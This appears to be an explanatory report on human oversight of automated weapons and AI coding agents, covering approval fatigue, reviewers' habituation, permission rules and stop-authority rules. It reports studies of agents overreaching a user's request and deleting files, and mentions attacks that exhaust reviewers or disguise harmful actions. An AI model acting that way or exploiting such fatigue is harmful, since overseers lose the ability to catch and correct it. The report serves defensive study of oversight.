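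### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

Like Patriot, the US Navy's ship-based Aegis system tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire without human approval. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare how the Army and the Navy used these similar systems.

| | Army and Patriot | Navy and Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Able to fire without approval | Yes | Yes |
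| Usual division of work | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Several qualified sailors help to identify a target and can do so manually even in autonomous modes |
| Message in training | Trust the system | Parts of the system may fail |
| Best-known disaster | Two friendly aircraft in 2003 | An airliner in 1988 |

In July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people, even though the Navy's approach sounds much safer. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack.

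The Vincennes crew was under extreme stress. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. All this made an attack seem plausible. The Patriot crews trusted a wrong display, while the Vincennes crew misread a correct one, so telling people to trust software less would not prevent both kinds of mistake.

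The Navy's skepticism about technology also had limits. A 1991 training manual warns that IFF equipment may fail and recommends sending aircraft to look at the unknown contact. But if time is short and no correct response arrives, it instructs crews to "assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that applied this rule to the Tornado would have shot it down too. A service that favors human judgment may still rely on a default when time is short, and that default may matter more than its general philosophy.

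We can't tell from these cases which service has the better record, because Patriot and Aegis had different missions and nobody has compared their mistakes per hour of use. Such errors also still happen on ships. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly shot down an F/A-18 from its own strike group over the Red Sea, according to a US Central Command statement reported by Janes. Both pilots survived.

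The Vincennes disaster led the Navy to spend more than ten years studying how people decide under stress. According to Hawley and Mares, the research concluded that good decisions depend above all on situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. It also found that people with marginal skills cannot develop this awareness, however good their equipment is, so Aegis operators needed training in making adaptive decisions and crews needed to train as teams.

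The Navy relies on several sailors, but extra people help only if someone speaks up when a colleague makes an error, such as reporting that a climbing aircraft is descending. Team training addresses this weakness. Airlines train crews to speak up, and Hawley and Mares cite Army-sponsored research in which similar training significantly improved the performance of military aircrews. The same research suggests that such training can partly make up for not keeping a crew together, which is useful for any organization whose overseers work in shifts.

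### Plans, orders and permission to fire

Armies also use step-by-step procedures to plan operations. In the US Army's formal planning process, a staff analyzes the mission, develops several courses of action, compares them and recommends one to the commander. Hawley and Mares think it is largely a myth that people decide this way in fast-moving operations. They base their training on Klein's recognition-primed decision model instead.

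That is a good reason not to make a missile crew compare options with a minute to go. It does not show that recognition produces better plans when there is more time. A staff with a day to prepare has time to work out a second option, and may find a flaw in the first. The slower process also leaves a record that other units can check, which helps when several units must carry out the plan together.

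Armies also need a rule for who may depart from a plan once it fails. Under mission command, a principle of US Army doctrine, commanders explain what they want to achieve and leave subordinates some freedom in how to do it. If an order no longer fits the situation, subordinates may use their judgment and depart from it to serve the commander's purpose, but they need to understand that purpose and have enough skill to act on it.

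The F/A-18 incident shows why this principle is hard to extend to automation. An experienced subordinate who heard "Bring your launchers to ready" might have asked whether the director wanted to fire, but the launcher followed its setting. Anyone who gives orders through an automated system needs to know what each order will make it do, because the software may not check whether that is what they intend.

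After the second incident, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, moved in the opposite direction from mission command. It stopped Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defense. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that war. But Hawley points out that a ballistic missile can arrive before a unit gets permission to fire, and that the units were lucky no more ballistic missiles came. Requiring central permission protects friendly aircraft well when there is time to wait for it, but may effectively mean not defending against a fast missile.

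Official policy had required "positive human control" of such weapons for years. Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined the phrase, and that officials considered the requirement met even if control amounted to little more than having someone at the console. The same weakness could affect oversight of AI systems that suggest targets if a rule requires an officer's approval but does not specify what the officer must check.

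The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was allowed to hold fire, but they had a minute at most to decide, and their only independent check was the Tornado's transponder, which had failed. They had also learned to engage early, and they thought that holding fire might get them killed. An officer who approves an AI system's suggested target for a planned strike is usually in less immediate danger, so an army can require evidence from a second source and let the officer refuse without giving a reason. These safeguards are harder to maintain when the target is about to move or the officer has many other targets to approve.

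## Does overseeing AI agents build skill or habit?

A Patriot crew may go years without a real engagement, but a person who oversees AI agents can make a hundred decisions in a day. Practice alone doesn't build skill, and they might instead get used to approving whatever appears on the screen. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to use AI agents on a large scale.

### Experienced users interrupt agents more often

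Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs software. In early 2026, its default setting was to ask for approval before each action, but users could turn the prompts off and let it run. They could also interrupt it at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people's behavior differed with experience. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns to around 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does after one message from the user.)

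Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. Beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, possibly because they have better instincts about when to do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly interprets the figures as a sign that oversight changes form with experience but does not disappear.

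However, experienced users could interrupt more often without having better instincts. Users who see a bad action in a permission prompt can refuse it, so they don't need to interrupt. Suppose, using invented rates, that people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they let the agent run, however experienced they are. If all sessions have the same number of turns, doubling the share of sessions without permission prompts from 20% to 40% would raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%. A change of settings could therefore produce the whole increase. Anthropic notes that its default settings may explain part of the change, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input.

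The data also do not show whether the interruptions were right. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), which could well be a sign of skill. But 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and another 7% because the user had enough help to carry on alone.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' coding sessions, found a lower rate of interruptions in Claude Code, which was stable over time at between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns. Users pushed back against the agent's response after about 46% of their prompts. They were evidently paying some attention, but people can push back against good work as well as bad.

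### Knowing the task and knowing the agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers more direct evidence that skill matters. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI model read each transcript and rated how much the user knew about the task. Of the sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' still ended in success confirmed by the transcript, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%.

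The model based its ratings partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so the ratings may already reflect how well the session was going. A session counted as a success if users got what they wanted, which is different from stopping an agent that is about to do harm.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test of oversight, in which 36 people who knew some Python completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that the automatic checks did not reveal. In two others, the checks failed visibly, and in the remaining two the code was correct. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 cases.

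| Self-rated skill in Python | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 17% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57% |

People who frequently handed long tasks to AI agents were not detectably better at finding the defects than people who rarely did. The groups were small, but the result fits Kahneman and Klein's point that people can be expert at one part of a job and not at another. It suggests that the night-shift engineer's years of repairing the shop's software are more useful than a year of watching agents.

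After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The researchers varied which tasks came first, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the increase. But everyone saw their results, so some of the increase could have come from practice rather than feedback. Still, the improvement suggests that people can learn this kind of oversight quickly when someone shows them what they missed.

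Participants' confidence remained a poor indicator of whether the code was correct. In 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, and seeing their results did not make these ratings more accurate.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, an overseer who has just caught an agent's mistake may relax as soon as the agent handles the next request correctly.

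### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Overseers at work usually get less feedback than those participants did. Many open-source software projects accept code from AI agents, but a person normally reviews each change first. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 of these reviews, made over seven months in 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes. It compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

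| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviewer asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Comments became rarer as well. Reviewers left 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, a growing backlog pushed them toward approval, or they approved changes out of habit. They favor habit because they would expect reviewers with well-founded trust to approve more changes but inspect them just as closely.

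Comments don't measure how closely someone reads, which weakens this argument. If the agents' code had improved, a careful reviewer would also have found less to comment on. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality, and they note that the agents received updates during the period.

The study tested some other explanations for the rise in approvals of agents' code. Approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done, but hardly rose with the date once that number was taken into account. This is only weak evidence against better code as the cause, because each person's number of reviews also grows with time. Reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general, since approvals of code written by people fell in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 31% of agents' changes and 38% of people's. By June, they were approving agents' changes about 10 percentage points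 more often than people's. Reviewers may have become careless about agents, or they may have noticed the agents getting better, so this change in behavior does not show that their judgment got worse.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Researchers can test attention more directly by planting a request that everyone should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and answered permission prompts. During each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

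| Who reviewed the command | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|
| All testers | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) |
| Testers early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts | About 5% |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89% (937 of 1,053) |

The testers may have done worse than they would at work because they were in an unfamiliar environment set up for the study, where they had nothing of their own to lose and less sense of which commands were normal. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Anthropic also sells the product that contains the check, and published the results to explain why it was making the check the default.

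The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how an engineer guarding a live database would perform. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is very large, and both figures come from the same commands. The check's success shows that a reviewer could have recognized most of them as dangerous from the information available. Kahneman and Klein expected machines to beat people at highly predictable tasks like this one.

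The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. A specialist might do much better with the remaining 110, but the study did not test specialists. It also tested only clearly dangerous commands.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps is not safe, but points out that the check still lets through 11% of the commands. Anthropic also says in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. This leaves experts with the work where mistakes do the most harm, provided they review it carefully.

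Anthropic's other main evidence of approval fatigue is that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker than it sounds, because even a careful reviewer could have a high approval rate. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refused all the harmful actions and no others would approve 99.9%.

The contrast with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections are probably matters of taste, but people clearly do not approve everything an agent proposes. A plan is also easier to judge because users can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a single command may mean little on its own.

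### Careful with code, careless with commands

Developers' own accounts suggest that being careful about an agent's code doesn't make them careful about its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or connecting to the internet, without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, too close to show a real difference. Programmers have long reviewed code, but most are new to approving an agent's commands.

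Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents were not more careful either. Of these developers, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This is more likely because people who approve freely run into more problems than because awareness makes them careless. However, developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to the code were less likely to approve, without close review, destructive commands or requests to read passwords and other secrets.

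Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Among these respondents, 34% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and only 48% said they read them carefully. People tend to overestimate their own diligence, so the real figures may be worse.

But the practitioners scrutinized some requests more than others. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration attention, and in that respect resembles skill, but it works only as long as dangerous requests look unusual. One interviewee said they were quite concerned about permissions at first but lost interest after the agent kept asking for similar ones. That person would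 pay very little attention to a harmful request that resembled the earlier ones.

Attackers could exploit this. According to the Singapore Consensus, researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

Sometimes an approval prompt contains nothing for an expert to recognize. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had chosen to approve all actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, some of which were also among the 80, users had approved a prompt that did not make clear what would happen to their files. Such a prompt may show a short, routine-looking command that runs a script, but not what the script will do.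 These are all reports of failures, so they can't show how often user review prevents damage. They do suggest that some apparent approval fatigue is really a lack of information, which more practice won't fix.

### Why rules that said "ask" blocked less

A standing rule should help with approval fatigue. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They all supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Yan compared three ways of handling permission:

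- **Per-action approval.** People approved or refused every action.
- **Automated review.** An AI model let 8 actions through and passed the other 10 to the person, including all 7 that overreached.
- **Standing rules.** People chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

Standing rules gave the weakest protection, blocking 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% under per-action approval and 54% under automated review. The difference from per-action approval was statistically reliable, but the one from automated review was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

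The main reason is that most of the rules did not settle anything. Of the 140 rules, 114 said "ask", 16 said "never" and 10 said "allow". An "ask" rule just sends the decision back to the person when the action comes up. The 35 people with standing rules faced 245 overreaching actions between them:

| Rule that applied | Overreaching actions | Blocked | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask" | 199 | 66 | 133 |
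| "Never" | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| "Allow" | 15 | 0 | 15 |

"Never" rules, which settled the matter in advance, blocked about two-thirds of the overreach they covered, while "ask" rules led to a block only one-third of the time. But "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

It is less clear why people with "ask" rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw, while people who had to approve each action individually let through only 40%. This may be partly because the strictest people had chosen "never" and so weren't asked. But that can't explain why standing rules blocked less overreach overall, because the overall figure includes what the "never" rules stopped.

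People were also stricter in advance than in the moment. Before the task, some said that an assistant should never take certain actions. When "ask" rules later required their approval for 56 of these actions, they approved 24. Every private-information action in the study was overreach, so a "never" rule for that category would not have blocked any legitimate actions, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

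Standing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person. But once Yan included the time people spent setting the rules, there was no reliable time saving. The saving would probably grow over months of use.

The study was a short simulation with four broad categories, no real consequences and no experts. It also didn't test automatic blocking, because people made the final decision on every overreaching action even in the automated design. The study is good evidence that "ask" is a weaker safeguard than it appears, but not that standing rules are a bad idea.

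Developers often make the opposite mistake and give agents too much permission. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a permission prompt, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. But 22% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

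Yan suggests that software could learn from people's repeated decisions and propose a narrow rule for them to confirm, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. If someone approved fifty requests without reading them, a rule based on those approvals would keep approving similar requests unread. Asking the person to confirm the rule helps only if they read the proposed rule more carefully than they read the requests.

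The online shop's rule that no agent may change order records at night means the engineer doesn't have to decide whether to allow a change. A rule that agents must ask first would require the engineer to decide at four in the morning, with 90 seconds left. An employer that wants protection from a tired engineer's mistakes needs a ban, even though it will sometimes delay a repair until the morning.

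### One catch every 74 days

Skilled intuition needs reliable cues and practice with quick, clear feedback. Anthropic's test suggests that reliable cues exist for obviously dangerous commands. Whether overseers get enough feedback to learn these cues depends largely on how rare harmful actions are.

If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and a reviewer sees 100 actions a day, a harmful one appears every 10 working days on average. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, will catch one about every 74 working days (10 ÷ 0.136).

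| Harmful actions caught | Average time between catches | Catches in 250 working days |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as for testers after 50 prompts | 200 days | 1 |
| 13.6%, as for all testers | 74 days | 3 |
| 39%, as for silent defects in the Python study | 25 days | 10 |
| 100% | 10 days | 25 |

These are averages, so a reviewer could wait much longer. At 13.6%, a reviewer has more than a one in three chance of going 74 working days without a catch.

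During that time, the reviewer gets plenty of feedback that rewards approving, because someone who approves everything without reading it will be right 999 times out of 1,000. The reviewer learns much less from refusals. A reviewer who refuses 3% of requests, as Claude Code users do, will refuse about 220 in 74 days. Only one of those refusals would have stopped a harmful action, and the reviewer will rarely find out which one.

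Reviewers can also learn from harmful actions they miss, if the damage becomes visible. People soon notice a missing database table, but they may not notice a leaked password for months, and by then nobody may connect it with a particular prompt. Reviewers may therefore get better at spotting destructive commands but remain poor at spotting leaks, without being aware of the difference.

Reviewing code or plans gives overseers a realistic chance of building skill, while approving single commands mostly gives them practice at approving. The reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study commented or asked for corrections in most of their reviews, and software tests or users' complaints can later show whether they missed something. Claude Code users reject more than a third of plans, so they get regular practice at finding fault.

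### When a new model changes the cues

What overseers learn about an agent can go out of date when its developer releases a new model. A reviewer at the testers' level, who catches one harmful action every 74 working days, would need almost six years to catch 20. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5 between February and August 2026. In those six months, the reviewer would have caught about two harmful actions, which is hardly enough to learn how one model fails before the next one arrives.

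A safer model also gives reviewers fewer chances to learn to recognize its failures. If harmful actions fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the average time before a reviewer caught one would rise from 74 working days to 735, or almost three years. Fewer harmful actions would be a large improvement overall, but the reviewer would be even less prepared for those that remained.

The work agents do also changes. In the 400,000 sessions Anthropic studied, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent running and deploying software rose from 14% to 21%. New users with different needs may account for some of this shift. Even so, someone who had learned to oversee an agent that fixed code would increasingly have been overseeing one that operated live systems, where a mistake can do damage immediately.

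People's trust in one agent may carry over to another even when their knowledge doesn't. Some of the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study handled changes from more than one agent. Their approval rates rose by about 9 or 10 percentage points for three of the four agents studied and fell for the fourth, though the numbers were small. If people do come to trust AI agents more in general, they may approve a new model's requests because an older model's requests were fine.

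Knowledge of the system the agent works on lasts longer than knowledge of the agent. Whether a table holds customers' orders and whether someone can undo a change do not depend on which model is in use. This may be one reason skill in Python predicted who found the silent defects and experience with agents didn't. It also suggests that in the first weeks with a new model, an overseer should rely on which records a request would change and what access it asks for, rather than on a feeling that the request looks normal.

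### Signs of habit in the records

An employer can look for signs that its overseers have stopped paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether overseers spend no longer on complex actions than on simple ones.

Shorter reviews could reflect skill or habit, because experts are also quick when a case is easy, as the world chess champions were. Failing to slow down for complex requests is more worrying. In the Python study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair, but participants who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking.

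Other measures worked less well. Dissanayake and colleagues found that heart rate and breathing did not distinguish the cases people got right from those they got wrong, and eye movements were unreliable. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were more useful than their confidence ratings, but only when compared with the same person's usual rating. An employer should likewise compare each reviewer with their own past behavior, since a pace that is normal for one person may be rushed for another.

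*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends moving people between tasks and sharing long periods of oversight across shifts. This should reduce fatigue, but it gives each reviewer even less of the already rare feedback. If four reviewers shared the 100 daily requests equally and each caught 13.6% of the harmful ones they saw, each would catch one about once in 294 working days. They would need to hear about one another's catches and misses to learn as much as a single reviewer could.

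## How to combine procedures with judgment, and how to train for it

People who approve requests one at a time all night learn little from it, so an employer can't wait for their judgment to improve. Because it also can't write a procedure for every request, it has to decide in advance which parts of the job to set by procedure and which to leave to the overseer's judgment. It also has to give overseers practice that the job doesn't provide.

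### Four ways to combine them

An employer can prescribe the first response and leave the rest to the engineer's judgment. The night-shift engineer would always pause the agent and save its log before deciding what to do. This stops people from approving a request only because they had no time to think. But the engineer may feel that the job is over once the agent has stopped, and leave the fault unrepaired until morning. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) recommends prepared routines for teams of people and AI agents, including "plays", which are coordinated moves that everyone learns beforehand. The advice comes from earlier research and two expert workshops, not from a test of teams with and without plays.

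A mandatory stop condition takes one decision away from the overseer. For example, software could halt any agent that tries to delete more than 1,000 records, however good its reason sounds. This works even when the agent is persuasive or the overseer is tired. However, the rule covers only what its author thought to count, so an agent could still do a lot of damage by deleting 900 records at a time. People may also assume that an agent is safe because it hasn't triggered the stop.

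An employer can also let overseers depart from the procedure if they record their reasons. Overseers then don't have to follow it when they can see that doing so will end badly, but they might depart from it for convenience and think of a reason afterwards.

The last option is to escalate the case to a specialist. Gaube and colleagues describe an arrangement where an operator monitors single outputs and a subject expert reviews borderline cases. This keeps difficult decisions away from people who lack the skill to make them, but it works only if the operator can tell which cases are borderline. Operators may also escalate anything they could be blamed for. If ten engineers each handle 100 requests a night and escalate 3% of them to one specialist, the specialist receives 30 requests and may become as inattentive as the engineers.

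These arrangements work better together. A pause gives the specialist time to answer, and a record of departures from procedure shows which stop conditions are badly set. But an employer still has to tell its overseers how suspicious to be before stopping an agent.

### A threshold for stopping

Suppose an overseer thinks an action has a probability *p* of being harmful. Let *C* be the cost of a needless stop, such as a delayed repair, and *H* be the harm that a justified stop avoids. On average, stopping costs (1 − *p*) × *C*, and letting the action run costs *p* × *H*. The overseer should stop the action when

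*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a needless stop loses 1 unit of value and a harmful action loses 200, an overseer should stop any action with more than a 1/201 (about 0.5%) chance of causing harm. An overseer who is 99% sure that an action is safe should therefore still stop it, because the remaining 1% chance of harm is above 0.5%.

Ordinary requests can still go ahead. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, an ordinary request has a 0.1% chance of doing harm, which is below the threshold. Even a fairly weak warning sign, one five times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones, raises that chance to about 0.5%. A request for access outside the agent's task could easily be at least that strong a sign.

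### Who may stop an agent and who may waive a stop

The threshold supports the first half of a simple rule, that any overseer may stop an AI system but nobody may waive a stop alone. With these figures, even a beginner whose suspicions are wrong 99 times out of 100 does more good than harm by stopping the system, because the 99 needless stops do 99 units of harm and the one justified stop prevents 200.

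To waive a stop, an overseer should be more than 99.5% sure that the action is safe. People can feel that sure and be wrong. In the Python study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants who missed a hidden defect were confident in the code. A second overseer helps if the two make different mistakes. If each would wrongly approve 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes were independent, both would approve only 1%. But if both read the same fluent explanation from the agent, they may make the same mistake. The second overseer should look at the log before hearing what the first one thinks.

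A shutdown required by a US nuclear plant's license is an example of a stop that operators can't waive by themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may decide not to enforce the requirement, but it expects its staff to do this infrequently and doesn't oblige them to do it.

The rule interrupts more harmless work when many people can stop the same system. If ten overseers watch an agent and each independently stops 2% of its harmless actions, together they will stop about 18% of them. Colleagues who lose work this way may start running agents where overseers can't see them. An employer can reduce the disruption by keeping pauses short and having someone review them quickly, without requiring more evidence before a pause.

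### When stopping is dangerous

The 0.5% threshold depends on a needless stop doing little harm. The figures in this table are invented, but they show how much the threshold can change.

| What the stop does | Cost of a needless stop | Harm avoided | Stop above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses an agent before it changes anything | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Interrupts a database repair halfway through | 50 | 200 | 20% |
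| Turns off a medical device that has no backup | 200 | 200 | 50% |

*H* must also be limited to the harm that stopping the agent would prevent. If the agent has already deleted half the records, stopping it saves only the other half. The Patriot crews in Iraq faced both problems, since they could have died if they held fire and had little time to change their minds after launching a missile.

So the rule suits AI systems that can wait safely, as most software agents can before they start a change. Where stopping abruptly is dangerous, the employer should decide in advance what "stop" means at each stage. It might mean finishing the current step and starting no others, undoing the step, or switching to a backup. An overseer could then stop the system on a hunch without working out the safest way to do it.

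The rule that no one may waive a stop alone needs an exception for cases where leaving the system stopped makes things worse while people look for a second person. The employer could name someone on each shift who may restart the system alone in an emergency and must explain the decision afterwards. British fire services have tried for years to manage authorized departures from procedure like this one.

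### Operational discretion in British fire services

Until October 2025, national guidance let fire commanders in the UK set a procedure aside under a rule called operational discretion. The National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC) publishes this guidance. According to NFCC's *The foundation for incident command* (2024), discretion was for rare or exceptional cases in which following a procedure strictly would prevent commanders from resolving an incident, or in which no procedure was adequate. Three purposes could justify it:

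- saving human life;
- acting decisively to keep an incident from escalating;
- acting because other people might put themselves in danger if firefighters did nothing.

The commander had to believe that the benefit justified the risk, depart from the procedure as little as possible, and return to it after achieving the objective. Fire services also had to give commanders a way to record their reasons.

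The London Fire Brigade's policy treats every use of discretion as a "key decision". The commander, or someone they name, fills in a log with the proposed action, the reasons for it, its benefits and hazards, any extra safety measures and an overall risk rating. If the incident moves too fast for this, they complete the log as soon as they reasonably can. They can also record decisions on video. Afterwards, the brigade expects the commander to help review the procedure they departed from. This is good because a justified departure is evidence that the procedure needs to change.

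In its policy, the brigade also says it wants commanders to compare options carefully before they try something unorthodox, but it accepts that they may not have time and that stress may push them back toward intuition or rules.

### Do commanders use discretion as intended?

Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, tested this with 43 experienced commanders from 15 fire services. Each commander handled two simulated incidents of about half an hour, in varying order.

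In one incident, five children had fallen down a remote sinkhole. The procedure was to wait for specialist rescuers, but the danger to life allowed commanders to use discretion. They could, for example, lower a firefighter into the hole on equipment that could not bring the firefighter back up. In the other incident, one apartment in a high-rise building was on fire, with little risk to anyone. The standard procedure was adequate, but some commanders departed from it without justification, for instance by sending in one crew without a second to protect its escape route.

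| Where the commander used discretion | Commanders |
|---|---|
| Only at the sinkhole, as the guidance intended | 5 |
| Only at the apartment fire | 18 |
| At both | 5 |
| At neither | 15 |

Only 10 commanders departed from the procedure when doing so was justified, while 23 did when it was not. Butler and colleagues suggest that stress explains this. The sinkhole was more stressful according to a blood test and, at one of four points, the commanders' own ratings. Laboratory studies have found that stress makes people rely more on rules. But Butler and colleagues did not report whether the most stressed commanders were the ones who kept to the procedure. The study also had only one incident of each kind, so the cause could be another difference between them, such as how familiar they were.

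The sinkhole result is also weaker evidence of bad judgment than it looks, because the guidance allowed commanders to depart from the procedure but did not require it. A commander who refused to send a firefighter into a hole with no way out may have judged the risk well, and the study did not score whether either choice would have saved the children. The unjustified departures at the apartment fire are more worrying because they suggest that people take shortcuts in familiar situations, where they are confident and the procedure seems excessive. A log may not catch these shortcuts, because people record only the departures they know they are making.

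An employer should therefore expect most departures from its AI procedures to happen on ordinary nights. Software can find many of them by comparing what the overseer did with what the procedure required, without relying on the overseer to report them.

### What replaced operational discretion

An NFCC committee approved the removal of operational discretion on 22 October 2025. NFCC's notice of the change, *Decision-making* (2025), gives no reason for it. The change was already under way in some form that June, when Grainger (2025), in *An Exploration of Operational Discretion at Fire Service Incidents*, invited commanders to interviews about why the sector was removing discretion and what might follow.

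The current guidance, NFCC's *Decision-making*, still lets commanders use "professional judgment" when no procedure covers the situation or when keeping to one "may have a negative outcome". On paper, this is a looser test than the one it replaced. Almost any procedure may have a negative outcome, and the passage on professional judgment doesn't list the purposes that can justify a departure or limit how far it can go. Commanders must still be able to justify what they did and, at larger incidents, keep detailed logs.

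Exceptions can also become broader when local organizations adopt them. Under Humberside Fire and Rescue Service's *Incident Command Policy* (2024), commanders were to choose the best option and "not be bound by procedures" if they could justify their actions, though they were also to apply discretion as the national guidance required.

Another issue is who may depart from procedure. After the Grenfell Tower fire, the public inquiry asked the NFCC to consider whether to discourage firefighters from departing from their instructions on their own initiative. The NFCC responded with new guidance for people not in command, as its *Ineffective decision-making by non-command personnel* (2026) reports. A firefighter who changes the plan alone may be right about one room but not know what the other crews are doing. Similarly, an engineer who lets one agent break a rule may not know that a colleague's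 agent is changing the same records.

### Three questions before acting

The NFCC's guidance asks commanders to check themselves before they act, using a method that researchers have tested. Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2015), in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue Environments*, gave 48 commanders one of two training sessions, chosen at random. Both lasted about an hour and used video of a car trapped in floodwater. After each clip, one group explained what they would do next and why. The other group had to answer three questions:

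- Why am I doing this?
- What do I expect to happen?
- Are the benefits worth the risks?

Within an hour of the training, the commanders took charge of three incidents in virtual reality: a house fire, a car crash and a fire in a dumpster. Two dropped out with motion sickness. The researchers classified what the other 46 did as assessing the situation, forming a plan or acting.

Commanders with the standard training usually went straight from assessing to acting, as Klein's model would predict. Those who had practiced the three questions formed a plan first more often, and the difference was large, at 1.62 standard deviations. They also showed signs of thinking ahead 11.8 times on average, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. They were no slower to respond to surprises, averaging 4.5 seconds against the standard group's 5.7, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

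In a second experiment, ten other commanders led real crews through the same incidents on a training ground. The new training again had a large effect on planning, but the difference in thinking ahead (4.8 against 3.2) was not statistically significant with only five people in each group. A third experiment, with a real fire in a building, also found more explicit planning after the training.

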